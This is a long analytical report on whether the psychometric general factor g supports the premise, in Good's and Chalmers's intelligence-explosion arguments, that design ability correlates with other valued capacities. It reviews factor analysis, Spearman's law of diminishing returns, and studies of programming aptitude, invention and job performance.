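# Human general intelligence (g) as evidence that design ability correlates with other capacities

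## The claim that design ability brings other abilities with it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again, until after enough rounds the newest machines far exceed people in ability. Each round uses a narrow ability, the capacity to create capable systems, which this report calls design ability. Most of what people hope for or fear from such a process concerns science, medicine, war, politics or happiness instead. Anyone who expects machines to excel at these because they excel at designing machines assumes that such capacities rise with design ability as designers improve their systems. This assumption is the correlation premise. A target capacity is one that people care about and hope or fear will rise in this way.

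For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a general factor called g. If human abilities are correlated in this way, perhaps the abilities of machines will be too, which would support the correlation premise. The strength of that inference depends on what sort of thing g is and on what the premise asserts, which is less obvious than it looks.

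### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

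Good doesn't need to assume that abilities correlate, because he defines the first machine as better than everybody at everything, including design, chemistry and poetry. The question returns with the machine's successors, since "better machines" might mean machines that are better in every respect or machines that are better only at designing machines. In the second case, the chain could continue indefinitely without any further improvement in chemistry or poetry. Good does give some grounds for expecting breadth. He thought the machine would have to handle ordinary language with great facility, so that an instructor could teach it quickly, and that natural language might be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. That would link linguistic ability to scientific ability. But these remarks are about the first machine, and Good himself called the paper speculative.

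The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in numbered premises. The first version assumes that every system's intelligence can be measured on some scale, and that each machine in the series creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount. The series depends on the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers sees several ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling. Returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% yields 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Intelligence may also correlate poorly with design capacity, so the more intelligent of two systems need not be the better designer.

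Even among people, greater intelligence may not bring greater design capacity. To make the thesis plausible, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average human being and argued that a relatively small difference in design capacity made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. In Thorstad's view, plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence but came nowhere near him in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad cites no measurements for this, so it is hard to know how often intelligence and design capacity diverge. Still, they are different abilities, and a link between them needs evidence. Thorstad allows that Chalmers could drop intelligence from the example and speak only of design capacity. But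 then the machines Turing designed would need some design capacity of their own, and it is not obvious that they had any.

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers discusses g when introducing a version of the argument that does not use the notion of intelligence. Chalmers writes that it is widely held that humans have a general intelligence, often labelled g, which lies at the core of cognitive ability and correlates with many different cognitive capacities. Some people deny that any single thing deserves the name of intelligence. Others accept the notion for humans but question whether it extends to arbitrary machines, or whether the correlations found in humans would hold among machines. A footnote cites the argument that g is a statistical artefact. Chalmers does not settle the dispute, and the new version of the argument does not depend on its outcome, so human g is at most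 evidence that someone might offer for one of the premises.

The new version concerns capacities, specific things that systems can do better or worse, and it has three assumptions. First, there is a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. Second, people can create systems with more G than they have. Third, there is some capacity H that people care about and that increases when G increases by enough. If all three hold, G and H will both explode unless what Chalmers calls a defeater prevents it, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Design ability is the natural candidate for G. Chalmers's own example uses programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H.

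Separating the two letters matters because the capacities that make an explosion important are mostly not the ones that could drive it. Chalmers mentions doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Being happier does not in itself enable a machine to build happier machines, so happiness will explode only to the extent that it correlates with a capacity that does amplify itself. The same applies to the other capacities. Each link has to be assessed separately, and Chalmers finds it more plausible at first sight for science than for happiness.

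H is openly defined by what people care about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected to this kind of human-centredness, complaining that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would distort what it was meant to measure. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant.

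### The formal argument

The formal statement replaces capacities with numbers. A parameter is a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system, and it measures a capacity if systems with more of the capacity always receive higher numbers. Chalmers then defines two links that may hold between a parameter G and a parameter H within some class of systems:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
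- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that every system with G above x has H above y. (There must also be such systems, so that the condition does not hold for want of cases.)

Under strict tracking, doubling G at least doubles H. Loose tracking requires only that H exceed any given level once G is high enough, no matter how slowly H rises. For example, if H is the square root of G, a hundredfold rise in G brings only a tenfold rise in H, which violates strict tracking. Loose tracking still holds, because H exceeds any level y once G exceeds y². Strict tracking implies loose tracking as long as G can rise without limit.

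The proof uses one more parameter, G′, which stands for the highest level of G that a system is able to give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying relative to us if our G′ is greater than our G, and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from us, meaning every system that descends from us through a chain of creators with ever higher G. There are then two premises:

(i) G is a self-amplifying parameter, relative to us.

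(ii) G loosely tracks H, downstream from us.

Premise (i) alone implies the explosion in G. Because our G′ exceeds our G, people can create a first machine with δ times the human level of G, for some δ > 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, this machine's power to create systems with G exceeds ours by at least the same factor. It can therefore create a second machine with at least δ times its own G, and the step repeats. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each machine has 10% more G than its creator (δ = 1.1), a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

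This is a strong assumption, as illustrated by a parody Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce teachers who are better still, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. The weak point is the assumption of proportionality, because a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

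Premise (i) does not mention H. By itself, it implies that there will one day be extraordinarily good designers of designers, but they might be hopeless at medicine. Premise (ii), which is the exact form of the correlation premise, extends the result to medicine, or to whatever H stands for. By loose tracking, there is a level of G that guarantees any given level of H, however high, and by premise (i) there will be machines beyond that level of G. The rate at which H increases with G affects only when this happens. In an illustration of Chalmers's, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. At δ = 1.1, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if H grew in proportion to G.

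Chalmers relaxes the required link between G and H in two ways. First, the link need only hold throughout one type of system, such as a particular family of architectures, rather than in every system that people and machines might create, provided that systems of that type can go on creating others of the same type. Second, G may track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, instead of H itself. It is not especially plausible that better designers are happier, for example, but it is somewhat more plausible that they are better able to create happy systems. If they chose to use that ability, happiness could explode as well, either in the main line of descent or in a line of offshoots. Even with both relaxations, Chalmers calls the extent of correlation between cognitive capacities "a substantive open question", but suspects that enough of them will correlate to make any explosion interesting.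 Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, rather than a lack of correlation, is most likely to prevent an explosion.

### Correlation, factors and g

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together across a set of cases. It is 1 when all the cases lie on a rising straight line, 0 when a high value of one quantity doesn't tend to come with a high or low value of the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A modest correlation leaves many exceptions. If two test scores follow the usual bell curve and correlate at 0.30, about 60% of people above average on one test are also above average on the other, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

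Scores on different mental tests all tend to correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. For example, people who are above average in verbal reasoning tend to be above average in numerical reasoning too (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019, *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*). Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, rank it among the most consistently replicated findings in psychology and give about 0.30 as the average correlation between cognitive tests. One could imagine a species in which verbal and numerical skill traded off instead, because time spent practicing one is unavailable for the other.

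A factor is a calculated quantity that represents what several tests have in common. Suppose every pair of tests in a battery correlates at 0.49. A single hidden score for each person, the factor, can reproduce all of these correlations if every test correlates with it at 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A test's correlation with the factor is its loading. The square of the loading is the variance explained, which is how much of the difference in people's scores on that test the factor accounts for, here 49%. The other 51% is specific to the test or due to chance. In real batteries the correlations vary, and so do the loadings.

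Researchers extract g from tests of many kinds of mental ability as the one factor that all the tests share. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and describes two main interpretations of it. The more common one is that g reflects a real attribute that differs from person to person and causes the scores to correlate. The other is that g is a consequence of the correlations, which arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, with no process common to all of them. Conway and Kovacs favour the second interpretation. They also worked on the paper by Schmank and colleagues, which points out that g follows mathematically from the positive manifold but need not explain it. The choice of interpretation matters for the correlation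 premise. If there is one general ability, a designer who raised it would raise everything that depends on it. If there are only overlapping processes, improving some of them selectively might mean that the abilities no longer rise together.

Chalmers's G and the psychologists' g share a letter by unlucky coincidence. G is a placeholder for any capacity that amplifies itself, and its definition does not mention tests. Psychologists derive g from test batteries such as the Wechsler scale that Schmank and colleagues analysed, whose fifteen subtests include vocabulary, arithmetic, digit span and symbol search. None of the fifteen requires anyone to create a system that can do something. Even in the one called "block design", people copy patterns with coloured blocks.

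### Correlation without tracking, and tracking without correlation

The name "correlation premise" invites a mistake, because a correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for tracking.

Let H = G/(1+G), and take ten systems with G equal to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their values of H run from 0.50 to 0.91, and the correlation between G and H is 0.89, three times the average correlation between mental tests. Yet H never reaches 1, so however much design ability increases after the tenth system, H will gain less than another 10%. No level of G guarantees an H above 1, so loose tracking fails, and premise (ii) fails with it. Many useful capacities could behave like this, such as the share of patients a doctor diagnoses correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. Chalmers's informal gloss on loose tracking, that a large enough increase in G can always produce "some small increase in H", would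 include this case, since H keeps rising with G. The formal definition excludes it, and the proof relies on the formal definition.

This example assumes that the values of H mean something beyond their order. If they only rank the systems, one can replace H with H/(1−H), which gives the same ranking and equals G, so the tracking becomes perfect. Chalmers notices this problem in the case of intelligence, where a change of scale, for instance to a logarithmic one, can turn a successful argument into a failed one. He suggests that degrees of the parameter might have to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The share of patients correctly diagnosed has a natural scale with a real ceiling. It is much harder to say what the natural scale for wisdom would be, and so harder to say whether anything tracks it.

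Loose tracking can also occur without correlation in the range studied. Suppose H is about 1, varying only at random, in every system whose G is 10 or less, and equals G/10 in every system whose G is higher. A researcher who could study only the lower range would find a correlation of about zero and might well conclude that the two capacities are unrelated. Loose tracking still holds, because for any level y greater than 1, raising G above 10y raises H above y. Proving new theorems may be a capacity of this kind among eight-year-olds, since practically none of them can do it, whatever their marks in arithmetic.

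Correlation and loose tracking also differ over exceptions. A correlation describes an average tendency, so a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with many people being strong on one test and weak on the other. Loose tracking is a claim about every system above a threshold of G. Raising the threshold can accommodate a single brilliant designer with very little H, but the claim is false if such cases turn up at every level of G, however high. Correlations among people may make premise (ii) more or less credible, but they cannot establish it, because everyone ever tested lies within the human range of G and the premise is about systems far above it.

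### Three questions for the evidence

Evidence on whether abilities go together can bear on three different questions. One is whether individuals with more of one ability tend to have more of another, which is what test batteries measure.

Whether two capacities correlate is a separate question from whether raising one raises the other. Across schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but nobody expects growth hormone to improve a child's vocabulary. The second question is more relevant to the intelligence explosion, which consists of deliberate increases in design ability, one generation after another. If two abilities correlate only because some background condition affects both, a designer who improves one without changing that condition has no reason to expect the other to change.

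There is direct evidence that differences in cognitive performance between people are a poor guide to changes within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 work on nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months. The researchers could therefore test both whether people who did well on one task did well on the others, and whether a person having a good day on one task was having a good day on the others. The general factor was much less prominent in daily changes within a person than in differences between people. On an index that reaches its maximum of 3 when all nine tasks load equally on the first common factor, the value for differences between people was 2.93. For the daily scores of single individuals,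 the index averaged 2.08, and 1.06 once the researchers had removed longer-term trends such as gains from practice. For almost all the tasks, an equation fitted to differences between people predicted these detrended fluctuations no better than guessing the person's own average, and sometimes worse.

Schmiedek and colleagues explain the gap by causes that operate at one level and not the other. For example, gene variants differ between people but do not change within a person from day to day, so they can make abilities correlate across a population without affecting the daily changes in an individual's scores. The study is limited as evidence about improvement because good and bad days are not lasting gains in ability, most of the participants were students, and working memory had to stand in for reasoning, since reasoning tests are unsuitable for a hundred repetitions. But it does show that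 a correlation across people cannot be assumed to describe what happens within one person.

Finally, a correlation between abilities in humans may not hold in other kinds of system. Chalmers considers it "far from trivial" that a measure which correlates with certain capacities in humans will also correlate with them in machines. People who take mental tests all have brains with the same basic structure, grew up over many years, and learned most of what they know from other people. Any of these shared conditions might explain why their abilities correlate. A machine need not share any of them, and its designers may change several at once from one generation to the next.

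## Correlations between mental tests in people

People with more of one mental ability tend to have more of others, and the evidence for this is among the strongest in psychology. However, the early claim that a single factor explains all the correlations was wrong.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman asked whether the intelligence that teachers and neighbours recognise in a child is related to simple laboratory measurements. He tested 123 people, most of them children. For the 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire, he measured the smallest difference each could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey and two weights. Their teachers ranked them for cleverness. To rank them for common sense outside school, Spearman questioned the oldest child, a girl who had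 known the others all her life, and then the second oldest before the two could confer.

Spearman's best-known table covers the 22 boys taking music lessons at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He ranked them by pitch discrimination, musical talent, and age-adjusted examination results in four subjects. One of the subjects, "English", included all the lessons taught in English, such as history and geography.

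| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. But the sample was only 22 boys, so each correlation is imprecise. By the usual modern formula, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest, 0.40, runs from about −0.03 to 0.70. The case for the positive manifold therefore depends on the many larger studies done later.

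In Spearman's village school data, the sensory measurements correlated with the rankings for cleverness and common sense at only 0.38 on average. But measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, and his measurements were poor, since the three sensory measures correlated with one another at only 0.25 and the three rankings at 0.55. He corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by √(0.25 × 0.55), which gives slightly more than 1. No true correlation can exceed 1, so Spearman read the result as a perfect correlation plus some error. He concluded that what the senses have in common is the same as what the kinds of intelligence have in common, and that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on one fundamental function. He added in brackets "or group of functions", which leaves open whether a single thing explains the correlations.

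### Why one factor was not enough

The claim that a single factor accounts for all the correlations is easy to check. If it is true, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should then give the product of all four loadings, so the three results should be equal. For classics, French, mathematics and music in the table above, they are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42.

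Most modern batteries fail this check. For example, a Scottish sample took a Wechsler battery that included block design, object assembly (a kind of jigsaw), arithmetic and digit span, in which people repeat strings of numbers. All the correlations were positive. But the product of the two pairs' correlations is 0.27 when the two spatial puzzles form one pair and the two number tests the other, and only 0.06 and 0.11 for the other two pairings. Each of the first two pairs has something in common that the other lacks. Spearman had found a small case of this himself when, after correcting for error, the element common to two Latin exercises correlated with the element common to two French exercises at 0.86 instead of 1. He treated such overlaps as exceptions among closely similar activities. As later psychologists assembled larger and more varied batteries, they needed more factors of this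 kind, each shared by a group of tests.

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed dropping the general factor. He gave people 56 tests and described the results with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. At first he treated these abilities as unrelated. But different sets of factors can reproduce the same table of correlations, and a reanalysis showed that a general factor could also account for his data. When Thurstone later allowed his factors to correlate, he found that they did, and tests designed to measure his separate abilities also produced a strong general factor.

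The psychologist John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 data sets. His model has three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as spelling. The middle level contains a handful of broad ones, including reasoning about new problems (fluid intelligence) and acquired knowledge (crystallised intelligence). The top level is g, which accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities. Suppose every test correlates at 0.8 with its broad ability, and every broad ability correlates at 0.8 with g. Two tests of the same broad ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two tests of different broad abilities correlate at only 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41, because they are connected only through g. A hierarchy can therefore accommodate both the stronger correlation between the two spatial puzzles and the weaker positive correlation between puzzles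 and arithmetic.

If design ability fits somewhere in the hierarchy, it should correlate more strongly with capacities close to it than with distant ones, which would qualify the correlation premise.

### Extracting a factor by hand

Psychologists often summarise the strength of g as the percentage of variance it explains, but this percentage depends on how it is calculated. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much people's scores on a test differ. Suppose four tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, and each is rescaled to have a variance of 1. Their variances add up to 4.

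A common way to extract a general factor is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the total variance as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 0.5, because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

The variance of a plain sum of the tests equals the sum of all the entries in their correlation table. There are four 1s, for each test's correlation with itself, and twelve entries of 0.4, because each of the six pairs appears twice. That makes 8.8. Halving every score divides the variance by four, which leaves 2.2. The component therefore explains 2.2 of the total variance of 4, or 55%. For k tests that all correlate at r, the same steps give

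share explained = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, the share is 46%. For a hundred it is 40.6%.

The correlations between the tests are the same in all three cases, so the general factor has not become weaker. The share of variance explained by the common factor described in the previous section does not depend on the number of tests. To reproduce correlations of 0.4, every test needs a loading of √0.4 = 0.63, and the squared loading is always 40%. The first component explains more because it is a sum of the tests and so includes some of what is peculiar to each of them, which is a sizeable part of the sum when there are only four tests. Even if four tests had no correlation at all, their first component would explain 25% of the variance. Knowing that the first component explains half the variance is therefore not enough to tell how closely the abilities are related,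 unless the number of tests is also known.

### Different batteries, different countries

Different batteries of mental tests yield very similar general factors, which suggests that g is not a by-product of the particular tests in a battery. In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues reported that the general factors from three batteries taken by the same group of people correlated perfectly. The follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), was a harder trial because its five batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The 500 participants, all Dutch seamen, were close in age and covered a somewhat narrow range of ability. The general factors still correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. The Cattell test consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, so its general factor probably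 includes a good deal of skill at that one type of task.

These correlations are between factors estimated by a statistical model that removes measurement error. People's actual scores on two batteries agree less closely. The agreement between factors makes it hard to dismiss g as an accident of the choice of tests, but it does not show that g is one thing, since two large batteries could give the same result by drawing on the same broad mixture of abilities.

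The positive manifold also appears well outside the populations that psychologists usually study. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, reanalysed 97 data sets from other researchers and found a general factor in 94 of them. Warne told Utah Valley University that they had looked for samples and countries where a general factor would be least likely to appear if it were peculiar to Western culture. About three quarters of the data sets yielded only one factor, and nearly all the others yielded several factors with a general one above them. On average, the first factor explained about 46% of the variance, much as in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, a study of 217 adults in Ecuador, found that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive.

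The number of positive correlations is more informative here than the presence of a first factor, because any table of correlations yields a first factor. People in some society who are good at one kind of test could be systematically bad at another, but this almost never happens.

### Are the tests chosen because they correlate?

Test makers want the parts of an intelligence test to correlate, so they may discard a subtest that correlates poorly with the rest. If they do this for long enough, a positive manifold (positive correlations among all the subtests) is guaranteed, and is better evidence of how test makers choose subtests than of how minds work.

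The same correlations appear even in the data of researchers who set out to find independent abilities, such as Thurstone and J. P. Guilford. Guilford's model eventually had as many as 180 separate abilities, but later analyses of his data found the usual positive correlations after correcting for statistical artefacts. The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed a set of independent intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and musical ones, but critics found that many of these also correlate. Gardner replies that the tests share a format and all require language and logic. That may explain part of the pattern, but IQ also correlates with performance on very simple tasks that need little of either, such as pressing a button as fast as possible when a light comes on.

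The reply works less well for abilities that nobody would put in an intelligence test. Gardner also counts bodily skill as an intelligence, and some critics object that it is not a cognitive ability. That is a reasonable defence of g, which is meant to summarise cognitive tests, but it does not work for the correlation premise. Target capacities are whatever people care about, and if happiness or wisdom turns out not to correlate with test scores, people will still care about it even if it is relabelled as non-cognitive. The positive manifold covers tasks that one person can finish in a short time and an examiner can mark, and many target capacities are not like that.

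### Weaker correlations at higher ability

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists now use the name "Spearman's law of diminishing returns" for the general claim that abilities correlate less strongly among people with higher general ability. If this trend continued beyond the human range, it would weaken the correlation premise, which concerns systems far more able than any human.

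*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an analysis of the effect in 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The analysis divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and extracted the first component from seven other tests. This component explained 36.2% of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers, which by the formula above correspond to average correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. When the analysis divided the children by spatial or numerical ability instead, the component explained 5 to 7 percentage points less of the variance among the high scorers than among the low scorers.

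Larger collections of evidence mostly support Spearman's law. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that average correlations and g loadings both fall as ability rises. However, *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that only a little more than half of the studies they reviewed directly confirmed the law. A later systematic review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in all, with 264,300 participants. The results predominantly supported the law in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, found the effect at all ages among 4,129 Germans who had taken Wechsler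 tests, and it was particularly large in young adults.

The evidence is weaker in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007), which tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The effect can also arise without any difference in how abilities are organised. In simulations in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020), illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could produce it. Such a disturbance lowers all of a person's scores at once, so the low scorers include some people who did badly on everything for the same temporary reason, which raises the correlations among them. Tests that are too easy could lower the correlations among high scorers,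 because the best people all get nearly full marks and the differences between them disappear.

The most recent studies fit an equation in which a test score depends on g and g squared, rather than splitting people into groups. If the coefficient of the squared term is negative, each further increase in g adds less to the score than the one before. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, did this for 17,979 American children, who took up to five tests on seven occasions between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade. Of the 34 coefficients, 26 were negative (−0.04 to −0.16), six were indistinguishable from zero, and two were positive. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of the individual scores of 42,207 German children and adolescents, reports an average coefficient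 of −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). So an increase in g probably does add less to test scores at higher levels of g, but the difference is small.

An effect that is small within the human range can become large outside it. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.7 at average ability, and the coefficient of the squared term is −0.046. Near the average, the test score rises by 0.7 standard deviations per standard deviation of g (15 IQ points). For people two standard deviations above average, the rate is 0.52. If the trend continued, the rate would reach zero at 7.6 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 214, and further increases in g would not raise the test score. With the coefficient at either end of its confidence interval, the rate would reach zero at 5.5 or 12.5 standard deviations.

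These figures are not forecasts. Beyond the point where the rate reaches zero, the equation implies that more able systems get lower scores, which is hard to believe, and nobody has tested a person anywhere near an IQ of 214. But the calculation shows that the human data only weakly constrain what happens at much higher levels, because a bend in the line so slight that researchers need thousands of children to detect it determines whether two capacities keep rising together.

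Specialisation may also weaken the correlations between abilities, even if general ability stays the same. Bardach and colleagues estimated how much of each score depended on skill specific to its subject. For mathematics, the loading on this specific skill rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.38 in fifth grade, while the loading on g barely changed. Correlations between subjects at Columbia University were lower than those Spearman had found himself, and fitted his theory less well. In 1904 he attributed this to students there putting their effort into the subjects that served their plans. He thought the natural correlations could be found only in schools where all the pupils study everything on roughly equal terms. The builders of a machine don't have to train it that evenly, so its abilities may be less correlated.

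### Covariation, cause and change

Adding more tests, people or countries strengthens the evidence for the positive manifold, but does not establish whether it comes from one general ability, overlapping processes, or abilities that help one another develop during childhood.

Correlations also don't reflect changes that affect everybody equally. Suppose a new teaching method adds ten marks to every pupil's arithmetic score and leaves vocabulary scores unchanged. The correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary stays exactly the same, because the calculation subtracts the average from each score. Someone who saw only the correlations before and after could not tell that anyone had improved at arithmetic, or whether the improvement had spread to vocabulary.

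## What test scores predict about programming, invention, wisdom and happiness

No standard intelligence test measures design ability, happiness or wisdom. To find out how these relate to g, researchers have to compare test scores with what people do or feel outside the test, such as how well they write software or whether they patent an invention. The correlations are mostly positive, but their size depends heavily on who is in the sample. Even if design ability and another capacity both correlate with g, they need not correlate with each other.

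### Programming

Writing software is one of the human activities closest to designing capable machines. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020), 36 adults who had never programmed learned Python from an online course in ten 45-minute sessions. The researchers measured how fast each person got through the lessons, how well they then wrote a program that plays rock-paper-scissors, and how many of 50 multiple-choice questions about Python they answered correctly.

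Before the course, everyone took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning in which people work out which piece completes an abstract pattern. The scores correlated at 0.66 with the speed of learning, 0.71 with the quality of the program and 0.55 with the multiple-choice results. These correlations are well above the average of about 0.30 between two mental tests. They are imprecise because the sample was so small. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for 0.71 runs from 0.50 to 0.84.

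Program quality also correlated at 0.54 with each of two abilities that seem less closely related to programming, numeracy and aptitude for learning foreign languages. In the best combination of predictors, fluid reasoning explained 50% of the differences in program quality, language aptitude explained another 9%, and numeracy added nothing. A combination chosen from seven candidate predictors in so small a group usually fits that group better than it would fit new people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the positive manifold does seem to extend to beginners' programming.

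After seven and a half hours of lessons, however, people are still beginners. They have to make sense of unfamiliar material quickly, which is close to what Raven's matrices measure, whereas professionals can also draw on years of experience. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) compared the aptitude scores of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company with their supervisors' ratings and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against a link. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about six times in ten.

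To overcome the problem of small samples, Schmidt, Rosenberg and Hunter pooled samples of programmers in 1980 and concluded that a widely used aptitude test strongly predicted success in both training and work. Their estimates included statistical corrections of a kind that psychologists now dispute.

Professional programmers may also differ from other people in something narrower than g. In *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning*, programmers did better than non-programmers on the harder figural problems, but not on verbal or numerical reasoning. If they had more general ability, they should have done better on all three. But a comparison of two groups can miss small differences, and we can't tell from it whether programming improved people's figural reasoning or people who were already good at it became programmers.

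### Inventors and gifted children

Patents are a more direct sign of design ability than programming lessons, since a patent requires something new that works. Finland has useful data on this because most young men there do military service and take the army's ability tests. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen, 2017) linked these test results to patent records. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even in comparisons between brothers close in age. Brothers share parents, a home and usually a school, so differences between families can't be the whole explanation.

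Family background also affects who becomes an inventor. In a later paper, *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used data on 1.45 million Finns and their parents to ask why the children of richer parents are more likely to invent, even in a country with low inequality. Parents' education seems to explain most of the difference, because the link with income became much weaker once the economists took education into account. They then isolated the effect of having a parent with a master's degree, and found that it was large, by using the distance to the nearest university, which affects whether people get a degree but presumably doesn't otherwise affect how inventive their children are. Educated parents could easily raise a child's test scores as well as the chance of a patent, in which case part of the correlation between scores and invention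 would come from family background.

*Creativity and Technical Innovation*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists Harrison Kell, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and James Steiger, provides the best-known evidence about people at the top of the range. In the late 1970s, researchers identified 563 children aged 13 whose scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, put them in the top 0.5% for ability. The children also took tests of spatial ability, which is how well someone can picture and mentally manipulate shapes. More than thirty years later, the psychologists looked up which of them had patents or had published in refereed journals, and sorted the publications into three classes.

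The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT together accounted for 10.8% of the differences in these outcomes. Spatial ability accounted for a further 7.6%, leaving more than 80% unexplained. So even among exceptionally able children, tests taken at 13 gave some information about who would hold a patent in middle age.

The researchers chose the children by their SAT scores, so the children differed less on the SAT than 13-year-olds in general do. They probably differed much more in spatial ability, which the researchers didn't use to choose them. A test can't account for much in a group whose members all have similar scores on it, so these figures don't show that spatial ability is nearly as important as everything in the SAT combined.

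Still, the extra contribution of spatial ability makes it harder to treat inventiveness as a by-product of g. In Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013), Lubinski described children with this talent as having under-challenged potential, especially for engineering and technology. If invention depends partly on such a specific ability, somebody could become a much better inventor by improving it without getting better at things that depend on words.

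### Job performance and range restriction

The largest body of evidence on test scores and achievement comes from research on hiring. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of selecting staff. It estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which became the standard figure. More recent estimates are considerably lower. Most of the dispute is about a correction for range restriction, the same problem that made the SAT look like a weak predictor among gifted children.

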